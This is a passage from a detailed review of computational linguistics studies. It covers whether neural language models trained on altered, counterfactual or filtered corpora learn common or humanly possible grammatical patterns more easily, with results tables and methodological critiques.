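| Mark the unusual case | 85% |
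| Mark the usual case | 68% |
| Apply to objects | 79% |
| Apply to subjects | 74% |

When a rule required comparing the subject with the object, the models' accuracy averaged only 59%. They nearly always put markers in the right place, so the difficulty was in determining whether a marker was needed.

The preference for marking the unusual case may partly reflect how often the markers occurred. Marking animate objects affected 11% of eligible clauses, while marking inanimate ones affected 89%. Across all 18 rules, accuracy was lower when more sentences had markers (correlation −0.56). Deng and colleagues point out that the six most successful rules showed no such relationship, but six rules are too few to be conclusive.

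The scoring may also have contributed. The researchers divided each sentence's total surprisal by its number of tokens, and a marker adds a token. Suppose an unmarked sentence has ten tokens and a total surprisal of 60 bits, an average of 6. If the model gives a wrongly added marker a probability of 1/16, the marker adds 4 bits, and the average falls to 64/11 ≈ 5.8. The marked sentence then scores better, even though the model gave the marker a low probability.

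This scoring always favours adding markers. It makes errors worse for a model that has seen markers in most eligible clauses, which is likely to add too many, but partly corrects a model that has rarely seen them and is likely to leave them out. Rules that mark the unusual case, which is also the rarer one, would therefore have an advantage. Repeating the test with total surprisal would show how much of the 17-point difference remains. The study also used only one random seed per rule.

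Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *From Parallels to Divergence*, avoided some of the problems of editing English by extracting the meanings of real English sentences and expressing them with 96 written grammars. The resulting corpora have fully controlled grammars but keep realistic combinations of words. The researchers trained three GPT-2 small models on each language and tested 34 grammatical rules.

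Half the languages had accusative marking, which puts a marker on the object. The others had ergative marking, which puts it on the subject, but only if the sentence also has an object. The table compares the models' accuracy with the number of real languages that have each combination.

| Basic order | Marking | Model accuracy | Real languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb-object | Accusative | 94.1% | 9 |
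| Subject-verb-object | Ergative | 89.3% | 1 |
| Subject-object-verb | Accusative | 87.0% | 29 |
| Subject-object-verb | Ergative | 84.6% | 16 |
| Verb-object-subject | Accusative | 86.2% | 1 |
| Verb-object-subject | Ergative | 89.0% | 2 |

Within each basic order, the models did better with the more common kind of marking, although the comparison for verb-object-subject is based on three languages. Across basic orders, accuracy did not match how common the combinations are. The most common combination in the table ranked fourth in accuracy, behind one found in a single language.

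Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld suggest that the models benefit when different sentences begin alike. With subject-verb-object order and accusative marking, "she slept" and "she saw him" both start with an unmarked noun phrase and a verb. Ergative marking would add a marker to "she" in the second sentence only. With verb-object-subject order, ergative marking keeps the beginnings the same instead.

The match with human languages was weaker for more complex constructions, including subordinate clauses and noun phrases that describe events, such as "John's destruction of the city". For these constructions, the models learned some combinations that are rare or unknown in real languages. Speakers may avoid such combinations because of how they use the constructions, and models trained only on sentences would not reflect that use.

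### Limited memory

If human languages suit learners with limited memory, models with limited memory should match human languages better. El-Naggar and colleagues tested this with their 32 languages that contain crossing dependencies. They compared simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and Transformers, each with about 200,000 weights. They also gave some networks a stack, a memory in which only the top item is available. A stack suits phrases nested inside other phrases because the network can store an unfinished phrase and return to it later.

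The experiments included two kinds of stack. A superposition stack blends the results of several possible actions into one memory, while a nondeterministic stack keeps many possible histories separate and is theoretically more powerful. The best model, a simple recurrent network with the less powerful superposition stack, had an average perplexity of 286, compared with 316 for an ordinary Transformer and 383 for a simple recurrent network without a stack.

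This model also did better on common word orders than on rare ones in all seven test sets, and the difference was significant in six. The ordinary Transformer did the same on sentences of nine or ten words, but it did better on the rarer orders in the four sets built around crossing dependencies. The researchers relate this to psychologist Elissa Newport's 1990 "less is more" hypothesis that limited memory can help children learn language.

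The correlation between perplexity and typological frequency may come more from the simple recurrent network itself than from the stack. Excluding the test set with the shortest sentences, the correlation averaged −0.51 with the superposition stack and −0.48 without any stack, where a negative value means lower perplexity on more common word orders. Training was also unstable, with large differences between seeds for some models.

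Another problem is that these languages have only two basic orders, subject-object-verb and verb-object-subject, and subject-object-verb is much more common in human languages. A model that learns subject-object-verb languages more easily will therefore appear to match human languages, even if the order of adpositions or adjectives doesn't affect how easily it learns. Comparing languages only within each basic order, as Kuribayashi and colleagues did, would avoid this.

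### From short sentences to long ones

Children may also take in simple sentences before complicated ones. El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026), in *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?*, imitated this by retraining models on the 96 earlier languages in six stages. The first stage contained only three-word sentences. Each later stage added sentences one word longer and included a few shorter ones to prevent forgetting. Training used 80,000 sentences in total, as in the original experiment.

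More childlike training slightly weakened the match with human languages, although the researchers had thought it might help. The table gives the correlation between perplexity and how common each word order is. A more negative correlation means a better match.

| Network | Test sentences | Random training order | Short to long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9–10 words | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| LSTM | 9–10 words | −0.31 | −0.20 |
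| Simple recurrent network | 9–10 words | −0.17 | +0.21 |
| Transformer | 11–20 words | −0.19 | −0.18 |
| LSTM | 11–20 words | −0.33 | −0.32 |
| Simple recurrent network | 11–20 words | −0.43 | −0.20 |

Most of the changes were small, but the order of training could greatly affect which languages were easy for a network. For LSTMs tested on short sentences, the correlation between perplexities with and without the staged training was only 0.04. The correlation was much higher between two LSTMs that differed only in their random seeds.

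El-Naggar and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated the match with human languages, if sorting sentences by length is a good imitation of childhood. It may not be, because children hear long and short sentences from the beginning, even if they absorb only part of the long ones. In the last stage, about three-quarters of the sentences had eight words, and training continued until the model stopped improving. Finishing on long sentences may therefore have affected the models as much as starting on short ones.

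### Why the studies disagree

Arzt et al. and Xu et al. both used GPT-2-style Transformers, so the choice of network alone cannot explain why their results differ. An obvious difference is that Xu et al.'s sentences had meanings. In invented sentences made of randomly chosen words, a model may respond mainly to the positions of the few predictable words, such as markers and complementisers.

The newer method, which expresses real meanings through written grammars, gives this explanation some support. Subject-verb-object languages did best with this method but worst in Arzt and colleagues' 10 MB corpora. But the two experiments also differed in the amount of text, the system of markers and the test, so the meanings may not explain the different results.

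The studies also made different comparisons. Xu and colleagues tested whether breaking one pattern in a largely harmonic language makes it harder to learn. Studies that correlate perplexity with the frequency of whole languages also test whether models prefer the most common basic order. A network could prefer harmony and still show a poor correlation because it learns rare object-verb-subject languages easily.

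White and Cotterell gave LSTMs and Transformers the same sentences, and only the Transformers had strong preferences, so architecture clearly matters. Arzt and colleagues' reversed rankings show that the amount of text matters too. White and Cotterell trained each model on just 8,000 sentences, so the preferences they found might not last in a larger corpus.

Tests on familiar words or sentence types can miss a failure to generalise. Tosolini and Blevins (2025) showed this in *Analyzing the Linguistic Priors of Language Models with Synthetic Languages*, using languages with between one and 64 verb classes, each with its own endings.

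Models trained from scratch learned to make verbs agree with their subjects more slowly when there were more classes. With one class, they reached about 76% accuracy after 100 training sentences, but with 64 classes they needed about 10,000. People also find complex systems harder to learn. With a million sentences, every model reached at least 97.5% accuracy on verbs it had seen.

The models did much worse on new verbs, however, and seeing one example of a new verb did not reliably help. When they had to choose an ending from the right class, the models trained from scratch performed at chance even after seeing one example. A person who knew the classes could often work out the other endings from that example. Tosolini and Blevins conclude that the models had mostly memorised which endings went with which verbs. A model's learning curve can therefore show a human-like preference for simple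 languages that has a different cause from the human one.

To find out which of these differences matters most, researchers would need to change one at a time. For example, they could train the same network on equal amounts of text from edited and invented languages, and test both with the same minimal pairs.

### Other reasons why a pattern might be common

Even if models learned common grammatical patterns more easily than rare ones, ease of learning might not be what made those patterns common. The argument for learning bias is that children sometimes misanalyse what they hear and tend to settle on easier grammars, which then spread over generations. But a pattern could also be common because it helps speakers make themselves understood, or because many languages inherited it from a shared ancestor.

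Communicative pressure favours languages that people can use efficiently. A grammar with no markers and completely free word order might be simple to describe, but listeners would often be unsure who did what to whom. Training one model on text does not test the effect of this pressure, because the model never has to convey a meaning to a listener. Xu and colleagues note that earlier researchers found real languages to be more efficient than counterfactual ones, with related words closer together and information spread more evenly through the sentence. Xu and colleagues suggest applying the same measures to their own altered languages.

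Arzt and colleagues describe simulations in which networks began with a language of mixed word order and settled on one dominant order just by communicating with each other. The effect was stronger in larger groups. This shows that communication can make word order more regular, but it doesn't explain why some orders are much more common than others.

Perplexity after training does not clearly separate how hard a language is to learn from how hard it is to use. Under their linking hypothesis, Kuribayashi and colleagues use it to measure both, since a word order that is hard to learn will also be hard to predict later. Learning curves are more helpful because they can show that an altered language takes longer to learn but ends up as predictable as the original, which would make it harder for learners but not for fluent speakers. Most of Xu and colleagues' English results roughly fit this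 pattern. The exception is English with verb and object reversed, which was still significantly harder to predict at the end of training.

Languages inherit and borrow word orders, so historical accident makes the comparison less reliable. Kuribayashi and colleagues counted each language separately, so a family with 200 languages had 200 times the influence of a language with no known relatives. They note that researchers could count families instead. If accidents shaped the counts, even a model that learned exactly as people do would not match them perfectly, and a different kind of learner might match them by chance.

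Communication and history may both help explain why languages mark objects. Deng and colleagues discuss a theory that speakers first added markers when an object was, unusually, the topic of the conversation. Later generations turned this habit into a fixed rule for definite or animate objects. Subjects are usually topics already, so they had less need of a marker. If the theory is right, models that learn from separate sentences would lack the conversational context behind this preference. Researchers could test the theory by training a model on whole conversations in which topical objects are marked, then training each new model on the previous one's output and checking whether a fixed rule develops.

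## Do models find languages thought impossible for humans harder to learn?

Small Transformers usually do worse on an altered language than on the original when the alteration separates words that belong together. When most neighbouring words stay together, as they do when a whole sentence is reversed, the difference tends to be small, and studies have found it in both directions.

The dispute began in 2023, when Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in the *New York Times* that people have an inborn universal grammar that limits which languages they can learn, whereas programs like ChatGPT "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". Bowers and Mitchell (2025) quote and defend the passage in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*. If the claim is right, models lack something that shapes human learning,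 which makes them poor stand-ins for people. But if impossible languages are also harder for models without a built-in grammar, the absence of such languages is weaker evidence that people have one.

### The experiment behind the claim

The newspaper article linked to a single experiment, in which Mitchell and Bowers (2020) trained LSTMs on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia (*Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*). In each altered version of the text, they put a marker at a random point in the sentence and changed what followed. One version reversed the remaining words. Another repeated a random word 23 times before the sentence resumed. A third replaced every remaining word according to a fixed list, so that "likes apples" became "copy Simpson".

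They then tested whether the networks preferred the correct singular or plural form of a verb when its subject was on the other side of the marker.

| Training text | Average accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 79.3% | 2.5 |
| Remaining words reversed | 79.3% | 1.6 |
| One word repeated | 73.2% | 4.6 |
| Remaining words replaced | 75.6% | 1.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Mitchell and Bowers concluded that the networks had no bias towards the kinds of grammar found in human languages. The evidence is fairly good for reversal, where the averages were identical, but weaker for repetition. The standard error of that 6-point drop is √(2.5² + 4.6²) ≈ 5 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a true drop of 10 points. Mitchell and Bowers also tested the networks after 40 passes through the text, which was too late to show whether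 they had learned the altered languages more slowly.

### Shuffles, reversals and counting rules

In *Mission*, Kallini and colleagues tested the claim on Transformers and measured learning throughout training. Linguists have no agreed definition of an impossible language, so they chose alterations they considered uncontroversial. These ranged from random word order to rules that look almost natural. The table shows the main ones applied to "he paints the old wooden footbridge again", with "footbridge" split into two tokens. The symbol # stands for a marker at a random position, and "-s" for a marker of a singular verb.

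| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
| Random order, different for every sentence | old . he bridge the again paints foot wooden |
| One fixed order for each sentence length | foot the . paints old again he wooden bridge |
| One fixed order within each window of three tokens | the he paints foot old wooden . bridge again |
| Every other token first, then the rest | he the wooden bridge . paints old foot again |
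| Reversal after the marker | he paints the old wooden # . again bridge foot |
| Reversal of the whole sentence | . again bridge foot # wooden old the paints he |
| Verb marker four tokens late | he paint the old wooden foot -s bridge again . |
| Verb marker four words late | he paint the old wooden foot bridge -s again . |

The control for the late markers was English with the marker immediately after the verb. Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 small with five seeds per language on about 100 million words of English. They trained each model for 3,000 steps, or 10 to 12 passes through the text.

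The learning curves separated clearly after about 500 steps. Random order had the highest perplexity, followed by the fixed orders for each sentence length. The shuffles within windows of ten, five and three tokens were next, with perplexity falling as the windows got smaller. Windows of three and the every-other-token order came closest to English, but English had the lowest perplexity throughout. The reversed languages were much closer to their control, and the languages with late markers barely differed from theirs.

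Kallini and colleagues also measured the surprisal of the verb marker alone. It was lowest when the marker came straight after the verb, and generally higher when the marker was delayed by four words than by four tokens. They then copied parts of a network's internal activity from a sentence with a plural subject into the same sentence with a singular one, to find out which parts determined the marker it predicted. All three kinds of model tracked the subject in much the same way, but the control model did so almost perfectly by step 1,500, earlier than the others. The models could therefore learn to count, but they learned the natural rule more readily.

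*Scaling Makes It Possible* gives final perplexities for most of these languages. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each altered language than on its control.

| Alteration | GPT-2 (0.1 billion weights) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 84% | 92% | 39% |
| Fixed order for each length | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Verb marker four words late | 32% | 13% | 1% |
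| Every other token first | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Reversal after the marker | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Verb marker four tokens late | 8% | 0.2% | – |
| Reversal of the whole sentence | 1% | −0.5% | – |

The gaps for rule-based alterations mostly shrank as models grew, so a preference found in a small network may not hold for Transformers in general. But the larger models had already learned ordinary language and were only fine-tuned on the altered text. Their results show how well a trained model adapts to altered English, which is a different task from learning a first language. Random order remained difficult at every size, as it would for any learner.

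### Twelve languages, then nine

*Mission* tested only versions of English. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on the same sentences in 12 languages (about 10 million words in English) and on nine altered versions of each language. In 11 of the 12, the real language had lower average perplexity than all its altered versions at every checkpoint. In Italian, swapping neighbouring tokens lowered perplexity slightly, but not significantly.

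The advantage of real languages over their altered versions often faded during training. At the last checkpoint, real Dutch was still significantly easier than all nine of its altered versions, but real English was significantly easier than only four of its versions, and real French was not significantly easier than any. With three seeds per language, a non-significant difference may reflect noisy runs instead of equal difficulty.

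Yang and colleagues also looked for a boundary between all the real languages and all the impossible ones. Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexity than English shuffled in windows of three, so no single cut-off could separate the two groups. A classifier that used the models' perplexities scored 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.47 for labelling every language impossible. Perplexities are hard to compare across languages, so the incomplete separation is weak evidence about how the models learn.

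In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv and colleagues applied six alterations to each of nine languages and reached the opposite conclusion from *Mission*.

| Alteration | Cases in which the real language was easier |
|---|---|
| Neighbouring words swapped | 8 of 9 |
| Whole sentence reversed | 2 of 9 |
| First and third words swapped | 2 of 9 |
| The other three alterations combined | 16 of 27 |
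| All six | 28 of 54 |

The other three were a fixed order for each sentence length, reversal after a marker, and a marker placed three words late after every verb. The total is close to what coin tosses would produce. Most pairs of learning curves were almost identical.

Some of these near-ties are unsurprising. Swapping the first and third words leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, so the direction of a tiny difference may be chance. The result for fixed orders by length is much more surprising. Ziv and colleagues report that swapping neighbouring words produced the most cases in the expected direction. The fixed orders must therefore have produced seven at most, so in at least two languages the model learned scrambled sentences as easily as real ones. Yet in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, GPT-2's perplexity on the same kind of language was 58% above its control.

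### Why did the results differ?

All three teams trained GPT-2 small from scratch, but on different text and with different settings.

| | *Mission* | Yang and colleagues | Ziv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Words and pieces of words | Words and pieces of words, except in Chinese | Whole words |
| Text per language | About 100 million words, mixed sources | About 10 million words, translated sentences | About 90 million words, Wikipedia |
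| Warm-up | 300 steps | 120 steps | None |
| Length of training | 3,000 steps | 1,200 steps | 3,000 steps |
| Runs per language | 5 | 3 | Apparently 1 |
| Computing time | About 24 hours per run | 10–12 hours per experiment | About 1 hour per experiment |

The tokeniser may have made *Mission*'s alterations more severe. Shuffling pieces of words, rather than whole words, can put the "foot" and "bridge" of "footbridge" at opposite ends of a sentence. Ziv and colleagues did not expect their tokeniser to affect comparisons between versions of one language, but the tokeniser changes what the alteration does to the text.

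In a warm-up, the adjustments to the model's weights start very small and gradually grow. Kallini and colleagues also tried warm-ups of 1,000 and 4,000 steps and the ranking of their languages stayed the same, but they did not report training without a warm-up. Leaving it out could affect the results of Ziv and colleagues more, because they averaged the gap between two curves over all of training, including the early part that a warm-up affects most.

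Computing time may be the most revealing difference. Ziv and colleagues used the same number of steps and nominal batch size as *Mission*, on broadly similar hardware, but their runs took about one twenty-fourth of the time, so their batches probably contained much less text. If computing time is roughly proportional to the amount of text, their models had processed about as much text by the end of training as *Mission*'s had by step 125. *Mission*'s curves did not separate clearly until about step 500.

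If a model has not yet learned much about word order, changing the order will hardly affect it, and its curves for real and altered languages will look alike. Ziv and colleagues did not include a randomly shuffled version, which would have tested this explanation because any model that uses word order should do worse on random shuffles.

They reply that an explanation based on learning curves should hold under any reasonable choice of settings. The ranking of *Mission*'s shuffled languages holds up fairly well. Yang and colleagues reproduced it exactly with a tenth of the text, and Kallini and colleagues' main findings held when they removed the part of the network that encodes each token's position. Results for reversing whole sentences hold up much less well.

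| Study | Result of reversing whole sentences |
|---|---|
| *Mission* | Slightly harder than the control, and slightly harder than partial reversal |
| *Scaling Makes It Possible*, GPT-2 | 1% higher perplexity than the control, and easier than partial reversal |
| Yang and colleagues | Harder on average, but not significantly by the end in English, French or Arabic |
| Ziv and colleagues | Real language easier in only 2 of 9 languages |
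| *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* | Average surprisal more than twice as high, from one run per language |

These studies disagree on whether reversal makes a language much harder, slightly harder or no harder to learn. For this alteration, the reply succeeds, and learning curves do not yet provide usable evidence for either side. No measure of learning is reliable if training is set to stop before the model has learned the relevant part of the language.

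### Are the hard languages merely complicated?

Bowers and Mitchell accept that some impossible languages are difficult for models to learn, but argue that this has nothing to do with human grammar. Randomly shuffled sentences have no word order to learn. Shuffling sentences in a fixed order for each length amounts to combining many random languages, one for five-token sentences, another for six-token sentences, and so on, which should be harder than English for any learner.

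They also cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that a learner that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others. It is therefore no surprise that a model does badly on some languages. They think its successes on impossible languages matter more, because a model that easily learns even a few of them does not learn as people do.

Futrell and Mahowald reply that all of *Mission*'s impossible languages were harder to learn than English, whereas Bowers and Mitchell had claimed that only two were. Both descriptions are partly right, because models learned every altered language less well than its control, but the difference was very small for several of them. Futrell and Mahowald add that a model can be informative without sharing every human bias.

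Complexity does not obviously explain every hard language. Putting every other token first is a simple rule with no randomness, and it still raised GPT-2's perplexity by 30% in *Scaling Makes It Possible*. Bowers and Mitchell could answer that the rule is complex for a network that reads from left to right, because the network cannot predict where the first half of the tokens will end. Yang and colleagues point out a similar problem with languages that fix a token order for each sentence length, since the length is not available to the model in advance. But calling the hard languages complex explains nothing if "complex" just means hard for this kind of network, so the argument needs a measure of complexity that does not depend on the model's performance.

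Kallini and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the models' bias towards information locality. A preference for nearby clues would explain why languages with smaller shuffling windows were easier to learn, and why reversal, which keeps neighbours together, made learning only a little harder. Transformers would then share one property of human languages without sharing everything that people bring to learning. This explanation is compatible with people having a universal grammar.

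Languages are most useful for this dispute when the theories make different predictions about them. Supporters and opponents of universal grammar would both expect people and networks to have trouble with random word order. Rules based on counting are more informative because many linguists consider them impossible even when they are simple.

### Counting words and finding phrases

Hunter (2024) argues in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* that *Mission*'s late verb markers do not provide such a test, although they were meant to. A constituent is a group of words that behaves as a unit, such as "the boat in the harbour". Grammatical rules often refer to constituents, but no known language has a rule that can only be stated by counting words.

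English questions show the difference. "The boat will sink" becomes "will the boat sink?" by moving the third word to the front, but "the boat in the harbour will sink" becomes "will the boat in the harbour sink?" by moving the sixth. A rule that always moves the word at a fixed position would fail, because the speaker has to find the "will" that belongs to the main clause.

In *Mission*'s counting language, the marker comes four words after the verb, while in the control it comes immediately after, so the two languages differ in distance as well as in counting. A model might do worse on the counting language only because it has to retain whether the verb is singular for longer, and a natural rule that operates over a distance might be just as hard to learn. Both languages contain the ordinary English rules for questions and agreement, so those rules cannot explain any difference in how well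 models learn the two.

Hunter suggests comparing two languages that both separate the marker from the verb. In one, the marker comes four words after the verb. In the other, it comes after the verb's object, however long the object is.

| Four words after the verb | After the object |
|---|---|
| he paint the bridge with great -s care | he paint the bridge -s with great care |
| he paint it with a big -s red brush | he paint it -s with a big red brush |

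If a model learned the second language more easily even when the average distances matched, it would have the preference that linguists attribute to people. The corpus would be difficult to make because a parser would have to find the end of every object, and linguists disagree about some of the analyses.

Hunter's other suggestion is to keep *Mission*'s control and count from the place where a word like "will" would go. "He always paint the old -s bridge" would then be compared with "he always paint -s the old bridge". This corpus would be easier to make, but the marker in the control always comes right after a verb, which makes it easier to predict for reasons unrelated to constituents.

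Kallini and Potts treat Hunter's pairs as new material for their research programme, and ask which models would show the difference between counting and constituents. Hunter does not predict the outcome, and objects only that *Mission* left the question open. The same objection applies equally to Ziv and colleagues' late markers, which they also compared with markers straight after the verb.

### What can people actually learn?

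People have learned some of these rules in experiments. In *Broca's Area and the Language Instinct* (2003), Musso, Moro and colleagues taught German speakers rules of Italian or Japanese while scanning their brains. Some rules were real, while others used the same vocabulary but broke supposedly universal principles. According to Mitchell and Bowers, one unreal rule formed a question by reversing the sentence, and another put the word for "not" after the third word.

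Mitchell and Bowers report that the human participants learned both the real and the unreal rules, though they responded faster with the real ones. Futrell and Mahowald interpret the results similarly. The Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' *Artificial grammar learning* reports instead that people could learn the new language only when it followed natural principles. The first two accounts are more convincing on this point because they agree that the participants learned the unreal rules, even though they come from opposing sides of the dispute over models.

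The clearest difference was in Broca's area, a brain region associated with grammar, where activity increased as participants learned real rules but not as they learned unreal ones. Musso and colleagues interpret this as evidence that biological constraints and experience work together in that region when people learn a new language. The participants may have treated the unreal rules more like puzzles, in which case their accuracy does not show that those rules could belong to someone's native language.

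An earlier study found that people could not learn a similar counting rule. Neil Smith and colleagues (1993) taught Epun, an invented language, to Christopher, a man with an exceptional talent for languages, and to a comparison group of other adults. Mitchell and Bowers report that everyone learned the natural rules, but only the comparison group eventually learned an unnatural rule that reversed the subject and verb to express negation. They add that nobody learned to mark emphasis on the third word of a sentence. However, the German speakers in 2003 did learn to place "not" after the third word.

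These experiments leave at least three human facts that researchers might expect a model to match:

- No known language has rules based on counting words.
- Adults can learn some of these rules, but respond more slowly and show different brain activity.
- Children could not acquire a language with such rules as their native language.

The first is an observation about languages, and it may have causes other than learners. The second comes from a few experiments with adults who already spoke another language. A model that learns a counting rule, but less readily than a natural one, could be consistent with the second. The models in *Mission* did roughly this, although researchers would need a linking hypothesis to match a measurement in the model to a person's response time.

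Chomsky's claim depends on the third, which nobody has observed and no ethical experiment could test directly. As Hunter carefully states it, the claim is that no child's ordinary development would ever produce a language with counting rules, even if an adult could learn one in a laboratory. Critics who fault a model for learning such a language are therefore comparing it with a theory's prediction. The prediction may be right, but the model's success counts against it as a model of people only if there is independent evidence that children would fail.

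Researchers also have no agreed order of difficulty for models to reproduce. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, accept that no natural language has counting rules, but say that linguists still lack a solid theory of what is impossible. They call *Mission*'s ranking arbitrary because it does not explain why one language should be more impossible than another, for example by counting the rules each one breaks. Kallini and colleagues were unsure whether random order or a fixed order for each sentence length should rank as more impossible. The fixed order lets a reader recover the original sentence, but it requires an elaborate rule that no person would be likely to learn.

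## What happens when evidence is withheld or delayed during training?

To test whether children must hear a construction to learn it, researchers would have to keep it from some of them for years, which would be unethical and probably impossible. Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, note that it would be difficult to ensure that a child never heard a particular verb in the passive. Withholding a whole language would do far more harm. Researchers know something about late exposure from deaf people who had no accessible language early in life, and about language loss from international adoptees. But these cases are not randomized experiments, and these people's lives differed from other people's in many ways besides language.

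With a language model, researchers only have to delete sentences before training or change the order in which the model receives its text.

### Removing one construction

Researchers call the first of these methods filtered corpus training, a name from a 2024 paper by Abhinav Patil and colleagues. A careful version has five steps:

1. Write a filter, which is a program that finds every example of a construction.
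2. Check by hand how many examples the filter misses.
3. Delete or rewrite those examples, and add other text so that the corpus stays the same size.
4. Train some models on the filtered corpus and others on the original.
5. Test both on minimal pairs for the missing construction.

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, applied the method to phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which "a" unusually goes with a plural noun. Their filter found 2,448 examples in a corpus of 100 million words, or about one in every 5,000 utterances. They removed them all and repeated other utterances to restore the corpus to its original length.

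Each test item compared a correct phrase, such as "a whopping ninety pages", with four faulty ones: "a ninety whopping pages", "whopping ninety pages", "a ninety pages" and "a whopping pages". A model passed an item only if it scored the correct phrase above all four. If each comparison were a coin toss, a model would pass (1/2)⁴ = 6.25% of items. Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70%, and those that had seen none of the detected examples passed 47%.

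In a more demanding comparison, Misra and Mahowald replaced the examples with ungrammatical phrases like "ninety whopping a pages". The models scored only 37% on that order, although they had seen it many times, and about 43% on the real order, which they had not seen. The rest of English therefore seems to help models learn "a whopping ninety pages" in a way that it does not help them learn the scrambled version.

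Phrases like "a few days is all we need" probably help models learn the rare construction, because they also treat several days as a single amount. Removing these and similar phrases from the training data made unseen examples of the construction 36.5% less likely on average. Removing the same amount of unrelated text had little effect.

### What gets past the filter

If a filter misses some of the examples it is meant to remove, a model may learn from those and appear to have learned without any. Misra and Mahowald checked their filter against a very loose search, and it caught 17 of 18 examples. They then assumed that it had missed 300 in the whole corpus and tested whether so few could matter by planting 300 scrambled phrases among the normal ones, which did not change their conclusions.

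The paper describes 300 as a conservatively high number, and it is about twice what a miss rate of 1 in 18 would imply. But 18 examples give a very rough estimate of the miss rate, which could plausibly be as high as 27%. That would leave about 900 examples in the corpus.

Even a perfect filter removes only direct evidence, meaning examples of the construction itself. It leaves indirect evidence, meaning related sentences that a learner could generalise from. Patil and colleagues removed the direct evidence for 15 grammatical phenomena, one at a time, and the effects on accuracy were generally modest. Unless the filters missed many direct examples, the models must have learned much of what they knew about these phenomena from indirect evidence.

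Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, set out to identify it for the same 15 phenomena. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence affected what a model learned:

change in test error without sentence *i* ≈ (1/*N*) *q*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of training sentences, *g*ᵢ is the gradient of the model's error on sentence *i* (how that error changes as each weight changes), and *q* is the gradient of its error on the minimal pairs. *H* describes the curvature of the training error. If the two gradients point the same way, learning from the sentence also reduces error on the minimal pairs. The formula is only an approximation for neural networks, so Dai and colleagues checked it by retraining.

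For each phenomenon, the researchers deleted the 60,000 most influential sentences that the filter had not marked as direct evidence, about 2.5% of the corpus. Although the direct evidence was still there, accuracy on new test pairs fell by 3 to 44 percentage points more than when they deleted random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median difference was about 12 points. Deleting the sentences that mattered for one phenomenon hardly affected accuracy on the others.

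Many of the influential sentences contained part of the structure being tested. For example, one test checked whether models preferred "themselves" to "itself" in "a lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". One influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a plural subject and the same pronoun but no relative clause between them.

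Scores generally dropped most on phenomena the models had barely learned, where deleting text may only have changed how they responded to the test's stock phrases. Dai and colleagues did not check their 60,000 sentences by hand for direct examples, although Patil's filters were designed to remove too much rather than too little.

Children may get different indirect evidence than a model trained on Wikipedia does. For *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), Yang, Bisazza and colleagues therefore trained models on 10 to 100 million words drawn largely from speech and simple writing. They tested constructions for which children seem to have very little direct evidence, such as questions like "will the man who did read the book leave?" Their neural models did better than chance after 10 million words, but children learned most of the constructions from less input.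 Neither the amount of text nor the amount of direct evidence could explain this gap.

### The order of several modifiers

Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld used filtering to imitate Jennifer Culbertson and David Adger's 2014 artificial language learning experiment. In that experiment, English speakers preferred "mugs green these", where the word order follows meaning, to "mugs these green". Word order also follows meaning when the modifiers come before the noun in English, as in "these green mugs", and it did so in 472 of the 576 languages in a 2018 survey.

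The researchers wanted to train models on text in which no noun had more than one of three kinds of modifier: a demonstrative ("these"), a numeral or an adjective. They parsed about six million Wikipedia sentences and found 148,367 that broke this rule. They replaced these with 664,272 rewritten sentences that kept only one modifier per noun. For example, "these two dogs barked" would become "these dogs barked" and "two dogs barked".

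They tested the trained networks, five of each size, on 150 phrases, 50 for each pair of modifier types. For modifiers M₁ and M₂, a noun N and the preceding words *c*, the strength of a model's preference was

Δ = log P(M₁ M₂ N | *c*) − log P(M₂ M₁ N | *c*)

where M₁ M₂ N is the human-like order. A positive value means that the model preferred "these two dogs" to "two these dogs".

| Weights in the network | Average Δ | Human-like order preferred, all 150 items | Demonstrative with numeral | Average of the other two pairs |
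|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 million | 1.12 | 76% | 94% | 67% |
| 110 million | 1.11 | 73% | 94% | 63% |
| 350 million | 0.87 | 70% | 80% | 65% |

If the logarithms are natural, a Δ of 1.12 means the human-like order was typically about three times as probable as the alternative. Networks of all three sizes gave it the higher probability significantly more often than chance. The differences between sizes were small, and the larger networks were slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, so the experiment does not show what a more capable model would do.

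People showed the strongest preference when a demonstrative was paired with an adjective, as in "mugs green these". The models showed their weakest preference with that pair and their strongest when a demonstrative was paired with a numeral.

Frequency does not explain the models' pattern. Demonstratives were the rarest modifiers in the corpus, with about 124,000 examples, compared with 1.3 million numerals and 4.2 million adjectives.

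Another possibility is word association. Adjectives tend to go with particular nouns, as "fluffy" does with "dog", whereas "these" goes with almost anything. A learner that kept closely associated words together would therefore put adjectives next to the noun. Pointwise mutual information measures this association:

PMI = log [P(noun, modifier) / (P(noun) × P(modifier))]

The probabilities come only from phrases with the same type of modifier. Suppose "fluffy" makes up 1% of the adjectives in such phrases and "dog" makes up 1% of the nouns. If the two words occurred independently, "fluffy dog" would make up 0.01% of the phrases. If it makes up 0.1% instead, its PMI is log 10 ≈ 2.3.

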